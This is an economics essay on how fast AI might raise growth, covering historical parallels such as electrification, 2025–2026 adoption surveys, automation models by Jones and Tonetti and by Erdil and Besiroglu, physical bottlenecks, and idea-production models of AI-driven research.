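The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories worked. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts running at the same speed. Owners therefore built factories on many floors around the engine, according to History News Network.

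A factory owner who only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then place machines in the order the work passed through them. This required new buildings, jobs and training, and firms had to experiment to find which arrangements worked.

Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899, 11% in 1904 and more than half only in the 1920s, according to *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Total factor productivity in manufacturing surged between 1919 and 1929, and David found that the surge was strongly associated with the switch to a separate motor for each machine.

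Factory owners were slow to reorganise, but for the first twenty years they were also waiting for the technology itself. Engineers did not have all the main components of a universal electricity supply until about 1902. The real price of power fell by only 1.3% a year in the decade before that, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

David also points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after it has passed the halfway mark. Suppose it cuts costs by 30% wherever firms use it, and its share of production, x, follows an S-shaped curve. Its contribution to growth at any moment is then proportional to

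x(1 − x) / (1 − 0.3x),

which peaks when x is about 54%. At 5%, where electric motors stood in 1899, the contribution is only a sixth of its peak. At 25% it is already two thirds. A weak effect is therefore normal at the very start, but harder to explain once a quarter of production has fully changed over. David warns against treating the electrical precedent as a forecast, since nothing guarantees that a surge will follow.

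### Steam and computers

Steam power contributed 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, and then 0.38% a year for another 20 in the mid-nineteenth century, according to Inference Magazine. Over the 40 years, that adds up to about 12%.

The microprocessor appeared in 1971, yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. One explanation is that computers were still a small part of the economy. David cites Daniel Sichel's estimates that, from 1987 to 1993, hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. Multiplying each share by its growth rate and adding the results gives a contribution to economic growth of about 0.26 percentage points a year.

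David accepted that this might be right but thought it left much of the weak productivity growth of those years unexplained. He also blamed the way firms used personal computers. Employees received general-purpose machines and produced better-looking reports, but the organisation of work stayed much the same. Firms tended to begin with whatever required the least reorganisation. Owning a computer could also cost a business ten times its purchase price. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

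### Why productivity can dip before it rises

Suppose a bakery with 20 bakers asks one of them to spend a year working out a better routine. It sells 5% fewer loaves for the same paid hours, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. But the bakery has also produced the routine, a valuable asset that statisticians do not count as output. Once the bakers start using it, the bakery sells more loaves with no measured increase in inputs, and measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity.

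Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the shape of the letter, which dips before it climbs. They estimate that American TFP in 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once the hidden investments that go with computers and software are counted. In their 2018 working paper, they put the gap in 2004 at 11.3%. These estimates imply that official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2017.

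An error of that size could hide the early gains from AI, but not explosive growth. If the economy grew by 30% in a year and the statistics showed no growth, firms would have to be putting almost a quarter of everything they produced into reorganisation that nobody measured.

### The same gain at different speeds

A level effect adds more to annual growth the faster the technology spreads. The table shows the added growth from three gains, in percentage points per year. The larger two are Jones and Tonetti's results for free cognitive labour at σ = 0.5, before and after workers and capital fully adjust.

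| Total rise in output | Over 40 years | Over 20 years | Over 10 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| 200% | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 24.6 |

If output triples within five years on top of ordinary growth of 2% a year, the economy grows by about 27% a year, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. If the same tripling takes 40 years, the economy grows by less than 5% a year. So people who agree completely about what AI can do may still disagree about whether it will transform the economy at once.

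### How many firms use AI now?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any part of their work in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence", because of a presidential order that renamed existing AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The share answering yes was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the second, but these figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

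Large firms are well ahead in using AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use it. Weighting firms by number of employees therefore gives a higher adoption rate, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts at 32% last winter, compared with 18% unweighted. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Small firms face a lack of money and specialised skills, legal uncertainty, and difficulty connecting AI to their existing systems.

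Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. A Goldman Sachs survey found 86% among small American firms, but everyone surveyed had taken part in the bank's business programme (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

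These figures are a poor guide to how much work AI does. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the small firms that used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. But hours of use are becoming a weaker measure, because a person can now spend five minutes giving an agent a task that would once have taken them a day.

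*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. But only 37% of all respondents saw any effect on earnings, the same as the year before, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*.

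Under the formula above, if a quarter of the economy had reorganised around AI as thoroughly as factories did around separate motors, the effect on growth would already be about two thirds of its peak. Judging by the flat earnings figure, most firms seem instead to use AI much as offices first used personal computers, to help individuals with their existing work. Alternatively, firms may have reorganised but gained little, or competition may have passed the gains on to customers.

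### The argument for decades of delay

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and spreading those products through society. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in a laboratory does not change the economy equally suddenly. They expect transformative effects to take decades, even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

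Safety is one limit on how quickly institutions would adopt it. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. A more capable AI might notice such a mistake, but a hospital that cannot tell in advance which mistakes remain still has good reason to start slowly.

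Some knowledge comes only from practice. AlphaZero, a program that learned games such as chess by playing against itself, surpassed people within hours. But developers of self-driving cars have spent more than two decades in a similar cycle of trial and improvement, because they had to make cars safe in easy conditions before trying harder ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries to need their own cycles. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing with others what its AI learns.

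Liability adds another delay. Inference Magazine expects people to remain responsible for what AI systems do. If a doctor or an engineer has to approve every decision, work can go only as fast as that person can check it. The software company that He and colleagues studied dealt with a similar bottleneck by having people review less of the code, but a hospital may not be able to do that.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also expects delays, although his company would benefit from rapid adoption. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the economy*, he predicts that AI will improve very fast but that spreading it will "likely be more challenging than people think".

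### Reasons to expect faster adoption

A developer can offer a better AI model to every customer on the same day, over existing networks and computers, without running new wires to each workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making software available is different from getting people to use it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, a faster start than the personal computer's, but AI assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Their figures, though, come from before capable agents, when people had to operate chatbots step by step.

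Agents could also reduce the work of adoption. Early superintelligence should be able to read a company's manuals, question its employees, watch how they handle unusual cases and propose a new way of working. Earlier technologies, such as the dynamo, could do none of this. Inference Magazine expects most obstacles to deployment to shrink as models learn to handle long tasks. It expects AI to add 3–9% a year to growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end.

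*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds some support for this reply in Narayanan's own views. According to the post, he has described a future in which chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. An AI good enough to make those decisions could presumably also plan a reorganisation, but the chief executive would still have to want one, and managers who would lose their jobs might resist.

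Competition could force firms to change. New firms can build their work around AI from the start, as some factory owners did with electric motors. If such firms began with 1% of a market and their sales doubled each year relative to older firms' sales, they would reach half the market in just under seven years. If their relative sales quadrupled each year, they would take a little over three. Yotzov and colleagues find more use of AI at younger firms, but young firms might adopt any new technology sooner.

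New firms could plausibly replace old ones quickly in software, advertising or translation, where they need little equipment. Nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's survey say their organisation has already decided against buying some software because it could build its own. But a new hospital or electricity company needs buildings, licences and customers' trust, so an old one may survive for years even if it is much less efficient.

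The revenue of the leading AI laboratories has grown several-fold in a year, which is stronger evidence of adoption than survey answers because customers are paying. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data seem to come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical.

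Revenue shows how much customers spend on AI, which may be more or less than AI adds to output, because some customers are still experimenting and others would pay far more than the current price. Revenue is also still small compared with the economy. Every $100 billion a year is about 0.3% of US GDP. If revenue started at that level and tripled every year, it would pass 2% of GDP, roughly software's share today, within two years and 8% within three. Such growth would be strong evidence that AI was spreading much faster than computers did. It would also require enough chips and electricity to serve the demand.

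### Which of the old delays would remain?

Building a supply network would take much less time than it did for electricity. Data centres take time to build, but most workplaces are already connected to them. Firms could also work out how to use the technology much faster. Once one copy of an AI system has learned a firm's procedures, every copy in that firm can use them, whereas a factory in the 1920s had to train its workers one by one. The dip in the J-curve should be shallower too, because a firm could leave most of the planning to AI while its staff carried on working.

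Buildings and machines would still limit the pace of change. If equipment lasts 20 years and firms replace it only when it wears out, they can change about 5% of it each year. They would replace it sooner if the new equipment were much better, but someone would have to make and install it. Even if AI designed a warehouse for robots in an afternoon, builders would still need months to put it up.

Institutions partly determine how long safety testing takes. A hospital needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a serious error to be 95% confident that a medical system makes such errors in fewer than one case in 10,000. At 30 cases a day, that takes 1,000 days. A hundred hospitals that pool their results could finish in ten days, if they were willing to expose so many patients to an untested system at once. Some harms take years to appear, and pooling cannot shorten that wait. AI could help regulators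 read applications and design better trials, but legislators would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Adoption would therefore probably proceed at two speeds. If half of the table's 50% gain, in compound terms, came from office work within five years and the other half arrived over 20 years, growth would be about five percentage points higher for the first five years and one point higher for the next 15. The early increase would be smaller if office work could not deliver its full gain until the slower parts of the economy caught up.

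## What happens to growth as machines take over more and more tasks?

Growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks, but how much depends on the tasks that remain. If people always have to do some essential work, growth eventually slows to the rate at which they get better at that work. If machines can do everything, including building more machines, growth can explode. Early superintelligence alone would probably not cause such an explosion, because it would take over intellectual work but leave much of the physical work to people.

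The most detailed attempt to quantify this is the March 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti, who warn that their figures may change.

### Where past growth came from

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy has a fixed list of essential tasks. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm therefore switches to a machine when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving while the worker hardly does. Without a computer, a college graduate today is probably not much better at writing essays than one in 1950.

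Growth in TFP then has two parts:

TFP growth = b + k · d

Here b is the improvement common to all tasks, k is capital's share of income, and d is how much faster machines improve than people. In US private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and k averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that b was at most −0.1% a year and d at least 3.6 percentage points. By these estimates, all the growth came from machines improving faster than people.

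Improvements in machines would have added little to growth if machines had not also taken over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of later growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Tasks substitute poorly for one another (their elasticity of substitution is below 1), so as machines get cheaper at the same tasks, they take a shrinking share of spending. In this calculation, capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42%.

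The 87% figure is uncertain. It assumes σ is 0.3. At 0.1 the loss is 57%, and at 0.5 it is 134%, which means productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which came out at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate, the lower limit on d drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much. A summary of a talk they gave in February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed only about half of past growth to automation.

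### Three possible endings

Suppose people always have to do 5% of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If σ is 0.3 and people do no more of this work than before, infinite productivity in the other 95% of tasks makes the economy only 3.6 times as large. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%. Jones and Tonetti assume this is 0.5% a year, so growth would end up slower than it is today.

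If machines eventually take over every task, slowly improving human workers no longer limit production. Output then grows with the number and quality of machines, and growth explodes.

In the third case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The outcome depends on a feedback loop: automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research produces better machines that take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate of

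g = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. With n at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.8 gives long-run growth of 4%, and a Φ of 0.95 gives 19%.

Their estimate of Φ for American business as a whole is 0.95, so close to 1 that a small error could change the outcome. The draft puts capital's long-run share of income at 36%, but its own formula and printed parameters give 41%, which would raise Φ to about 1.1 and make growth explode.

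### How fast would it happen?

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration (19% in an earlier draft). All three endings look the same for about 75 years, so growth statistics from the next few decades could not show which one lies ahead.

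In a faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where d is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, but the model includes no limits on land or energy. In slides from May 2026, Jones showed a newer version in which growth reaches 13% instead of 10%.

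The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the United States has not followed it so far. If the same process started in 2026, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

In the slower simulation, firms automate 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, so automating half of them takes 41 years. In the faster one, they automate about 4% a year, and it takes 17 years. Early superintelligence might not follow either path. If remote work makes up about half of what people still do, AI that could do all of it might take over that half as quickly as firms could adopt the AI. Further automation would then have to wait for robots, so growth would surge and then slow instead of accelerating smoothly.

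The slow simulation fits the historical record better. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, engines, antibiotics and computers arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at that pace. AI might likewise replace older sources of growth as they run out. Even so, Jones told his Stanford audience in May that he expects AI to change the world much more over 30 years than the internet did.

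### When machines can make machines

A bakery that buys more ovens without hiring more bakers soon has idle ovens. Similarly, a country with a fixed number of workers gets less and less from each additional machine. This is the main limit on growth through investment. If machines can do all the work, the limit disappears, because twice as many machines produce twice as much.

Output is then proportional to capital. If machines do not improve,

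growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

The table assumes that 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if 20% of output is invested | Growth if 40% is invested |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 11% |
| $1.00 | 15% | 35% |
| $2.00 | 35% | 75% |

Jones and Tonetti's model starts roughly at the first row, with 20% of output invested. If machines produced no more per dollar than capital does now, a fully automated economy would grow by only 3% a year, so replacing every worker is not enough for an explosion. Output per dollar of capital might even fall at first, because the robots that replace workers also count as capital.

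At an investment rate of 20%, growth of 30% a year requires annual output of $1.75 per dollar of capital. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that machines improve by about 4% a year across the economy and 10% a year in the computer industry. Going from $0.40 to $1.75 would take about 37 years at the lower rate and 15 at the higher one. It could happen sooner if AI speeds up research. Growth would reach 30% slightly before output reaches $1.75 per dollar of capital, because better machines also raise output directly.

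### The case for an explosion

For most of history, growth accelerated. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when rising incomes stopped leading people in richer societies to have more children. AI could restore it, because an economy that produces more can build more artificial workers. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu argues that accelerations of this size are almost a historical norm, since growth also sped up after farming began and after the Industrial Revolution. The debate also includes a warning that a model becomes less reliable as people apply it to conditions further from those it was built to explain.

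Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an artificial worker would have to be. Even without any technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if a machine that replaces one worker costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At 20%, the limit is about $15,000. This happens to match their 2023 estimate of what it would cost to buy and run enough computing for one worker, assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second.

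If the brain performs ten times as many, the cost rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But computing prices were halving every two and a half years, which would cancel out the tenfold increase in a little over eight years.

Most physical work also needs a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of the calculation but mention that an industrial robot system costs around $100,000. Adding that to $15,000 of computing raises the required investment from 20% of output to 83%. If a robot did the work of four people, it would cost $25,000 per worker, and the required investment would be about 40%, a level some East Asian countries have reached. Cheap robots that work around the clock matter at least as much to this argument as cheap computing.

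Erdil and Besiroglu also think growth could explode for a while even if people keep some tasks. They find that at σ = 0.5, unlimited automation of 90% of tasks would make the economy 100 times as large. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold increase for the same case, because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that all the displaced workers and machines move to those tasks.

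| Tasks that remain | No one moves, σ = 0.3 | No one moves, σ = 0.5 | Everyone moves, σ = 0.3 | Everyone moves, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 20% | 2.0 times | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |

A 27-fold rise means growth of 39% a year if it takes ten years, and about 12% if it takes 30. The figures in the columns where everyone moves are generous, because a programmer can't simply become a nurse, and software can't become a crane. They also assume unlimited output from the automated tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American labour force.

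Laws could also create bottlenecks. If courts and hospitals had to keep people in charge, people would still do some tasks however good the machines became. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent an explosion, because governments would have too much to gain from allowing AI. They mention that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament repealed the laws by the 1840s. The comparison is limited because a country that wants human judges can enforce that rule at home. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

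### What if physical work stays scarce?

Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. For that to happen, AI and robots would have to be able to do almost every essential task, and do it more cheaply than people. Governments and customers would have to let them. Factories would have to turn out new machines very quickly, and supplies of land, energy and materials would have to keep up. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only 33%. They are not fully independent, since better AI would help with several of them, but missing any one could prevent explosive growth.

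Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, study what happens if the physical conditions fail. Their model divides the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people or AI can do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching need a lot of thought, but they count as physical because someone has to be there, so the division differs from the usual one between office and manual work.

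Kording and Marinescu treat intelligence and physical work as complements. AI could write better teaching materials, but pupils would still need a teacher and a classroom. So more intelligence raises output by less and less, however fast AI improves. As AI takes over remote work, people move into physical work. If the stock of AI is fixed, wages rise at first because the economy produces more, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages keep rising during automation and then level off.

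Some of the evidence for this saturation is weak. Kording and Marinescu cite research finding that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, but we can infer little from that about AI systems that companies can copy millions of times. Their stronger evidence is that computing became vastly cheaper yet added only moderately to growth. The levelling-off also depends on holding physical production fixed, so capable robots would change the result.

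Paying for the robots may be easier than making them. The United States has about 165 million workers. A $100,000 robot for each would cost $16.5 trillion, or roughly half a year's GDP. If the country spent a tenth of its investment on robots, it would take about 25 years to buy them all. It would take much less time if the robots could also build more robots, and the mines and factories that supply the parts. But a sudden rush of orders would raise prices until suppliers caught up.

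Energy and materials could be the next things to limit growth. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, points out that the world lacks the resources to make its present economy 30 times as large without profound changes. The world economy would take a century to become that large at 3.5% growth, but only 13 years at 30%. If energy supply only doubled in those 13 years, each unit of output would have to use 93% less energy than it does now. New power sources and products that need less energy might make that possible if they were built in time.

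### How much depends on σ?

These results depend on how easily some tasks can substitute for others (σ). Jones and Tonetti take their value of 0.3 from a review of many studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a different review, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87, and favour the lower value because such studies give only an upper limit for σ between tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses the equivalent of about 0.6. In its model, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI has automated 50–70%.

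*Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out that today's elasticity for the whole economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. An office can easily replace typists with computers while electricians are plentiful, but that does not show what would happen if the office had unlimited computing and nobody to wire the building.

Experience within single jobs also suggests that σ is low. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because their job includes much more than reading scans.

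Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for Φ that makes it possible to test how much σ matters:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. Only σ and x vary across the table.

| σ | Φ if x is 1.7% (whole economy) | Φ if x is 4% (computer industry) |
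|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

At the historical pace of automation, σ determines whether growth ever explodes. At the computer industry's pace, growth explodes at every value of σ in the table. A Φ above 1 means that growth explodes eventually, but not necessarily soon. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the delay, in years, is 1 divided by the product of (Φ − 1) and initial growth. With initial growth of 2% and the historical pace of automation, the delay is about 170 years at σ = 0.5 and 47 years at σ = 0.7. These estimates are probably too short, since the formula gives 23 years for the computer case and the full simulation gives about 40. Even with a higher σ, an explosion would therefore still be decades away unless automation also sped up.

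### Could the economy work around its bottlenecks?

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas companies would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. If all but 5% of tasks became nearly free, almost all spending would go to the remaining 5%, and anyone who could automate part of it would earn a fortune.

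Strong incentives to automate a task are a good reason to expect faster progress on it, but they don't guarantee success. Elder care and building repairs have been expensive for decades, so companies already had good reason to automate them. Early superintelligence might succeed where human engineers have failed, though it would still have to build prototypes and test them on real patients and in real buildings.

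Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since AI that acts like an employee could make up for slow growth in human labour. The model can already partly represent them, because its machines can fully replace people at any task the machines do well enough. Adding digital workers would change the forecast mainly if they took over tasks faster than earlier machines did.

Coey's point about tools may matter more for the long run. Jones and Tonetti assume that a better computer does not help people with the tasks they still do. If AI helped nurses and electricians improve at those tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, growth would settle at 2% in the case where people keep 5% of tasks. Coey offers these as ideas for new models and accepts that building one would be much harder.

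The blog Bayesian Investor disputes the timing. Its author expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that once machines can do every task the economy needs, σ will no longer matter much for human labour, and the remaining limits will be things like energy. He adds that the data behind Jones and Tonetti's model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

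The timing of this forecast depends mostly on robots. Its author cites METR, a research organisation that has measured rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and expects physical work to follow the same pattern. But software can practise on millions of copies of a problem at once, while a robot has to handle real objects that break, slip or differ from one house to the next. He accepts that robots' software is incomplete but thinks it mainly needs more computing power and data, and he sees signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware. He thinks the main constraint now is ordinary hardware engineering. Even if he is right, a good robot in 2030 would be only the start, because factories would then have to build tens of millions of them.

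The pay of electricians and carers could show early which side is closer to the truth. If AI takes over office work while physical work stays scarce, employers should compete for people who can do it, at least until enough former office workers retrain. If robots become good and cheap enough to do the same jobs, the cost of a robot will limit what employers pay a person.

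## Would AI that does research keep raising the growth rate?

AI that does research could raise growth for longer than AI that only replaces workers, because some of its discoveries would make the AI itself better at research. But each advance also leaves harder problems to solve. In AI research, the extra effort each advance makes possible seems to roughly match the growing difficulty, but in the economy as a whole, the difficulty still clearly outweighs it.

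### More researchers, harder ideas

Economists describe this with an *idea production function*, an equation that says how much new technology a given research effort yields:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, in units that make the two sides of the equation match. λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1 and β is 3, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as much research each time technology doubles.

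In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that industries from farming to computer chips need more and more research to keep improving at a steady pace. For the whole American economy, their figures imply a β of about 3 if λ is 1.

Suppose technology grows by 1.3% a year, and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. Research effort then keeps growing at its old pace of 3.9% a year.

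| Years after the jump | Growth of technology per year | Technology compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | the same |
| 1 | 9.7% | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 5.0% | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 2.2% | 1.8 times |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.1 times |
| Eventually | 1.3% | 2.15 times |

Technology grows ten times as fast as before at first, and still more than twice as fast after ten years. The extra growth eventually fades, leaving technology at 10^(λ/β), or 2.15, times the level it would otherwise have reached. Once firms have also invested in more machines, output is about 3.2 times what it would have been, which is a very large gain.

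*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the American think-tank EIG, raises the same difficulty for the idea of a "country of geniuses". Economic models usually predict that more researchers bring more growth, but the world has already added a great many researchers.

### When each advance pays for the next

Now suppose that research effort itself depends on technology, so that R is proportional to A^k. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to

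A^(λk − β).

Growth speeds up if λk is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λk is smaller. The boundary between a growth multiplier and an explosion is therefore λk = β. A one-time boost to research, however large, cannot move the economy across this boundary because it leaves k unchanged.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research into AI on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency, A, lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so k equals 1 and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this a "labour explosion", because the researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that would speed up progress more.

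How much progress would speed up depends on β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses estimates that every 4.5 months, better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a given AI system. In the table, the first doubling in efficiency takes 4.5 months, and λ and k equal 1. Ten doublings make AI about 1,000 times as efficient.

| β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
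|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 15 months |
| 0.8 | 13% shorter | 26 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 15% longer | 91 months |

We can't tell from past data which row is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for acceleration. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. One of the computer vision studies gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

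In the table's first two rows, the equation reaches infinity within three years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. He thinks such an equation could still describe a long stretch of rapid progress before AI approaches some upper limit.

He also points to the *generation time*, the time it takes to build an AI system and have it improve the next one. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. But if training and testing always take at least a month, there can be at most twelve generations a year. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last, but it could not become infinite in a finite time.

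### A threshold of 13%

AI software is only one technology among many. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models several technologies that speed one another up, while economic output pays for more research and more machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the resulting condition for explosive growth. A matrix records how strongly each technology or input speeds up the growth of every other, and growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds 1.

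Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises yearly progress in software by 0.6% and in chips by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises yearly progress in chips by 0.6% and in software by 0.5%. Neither technology can sustain acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. Together they can, because improving both by 1% raises yearly progress in each by 1.1%.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that growth becomes explosive once 13% of tasks are automated, if every sector automates equally. In the weak-link models of Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, growth explodes only if people's share of tasks shrinks quickly towards zero. A threshold as low as 13% requires the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) to be about 1, so that abundant output from machines can make up for the tasks people still do.

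A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let machines take over a fraction f of human tasks in both research and ordinary production, where capital already did a third of the work. With σ at 1 and a fixed number of workers,

k = f / (⅔ · (1 − f)).

The numerator, f, is the machines' share of research, and the denominator is the share of production that people still do. The less people do, the more a better technology increases output, and therefore the number of machines available for research. When λ is 1, growth explodes once k exceeds β.

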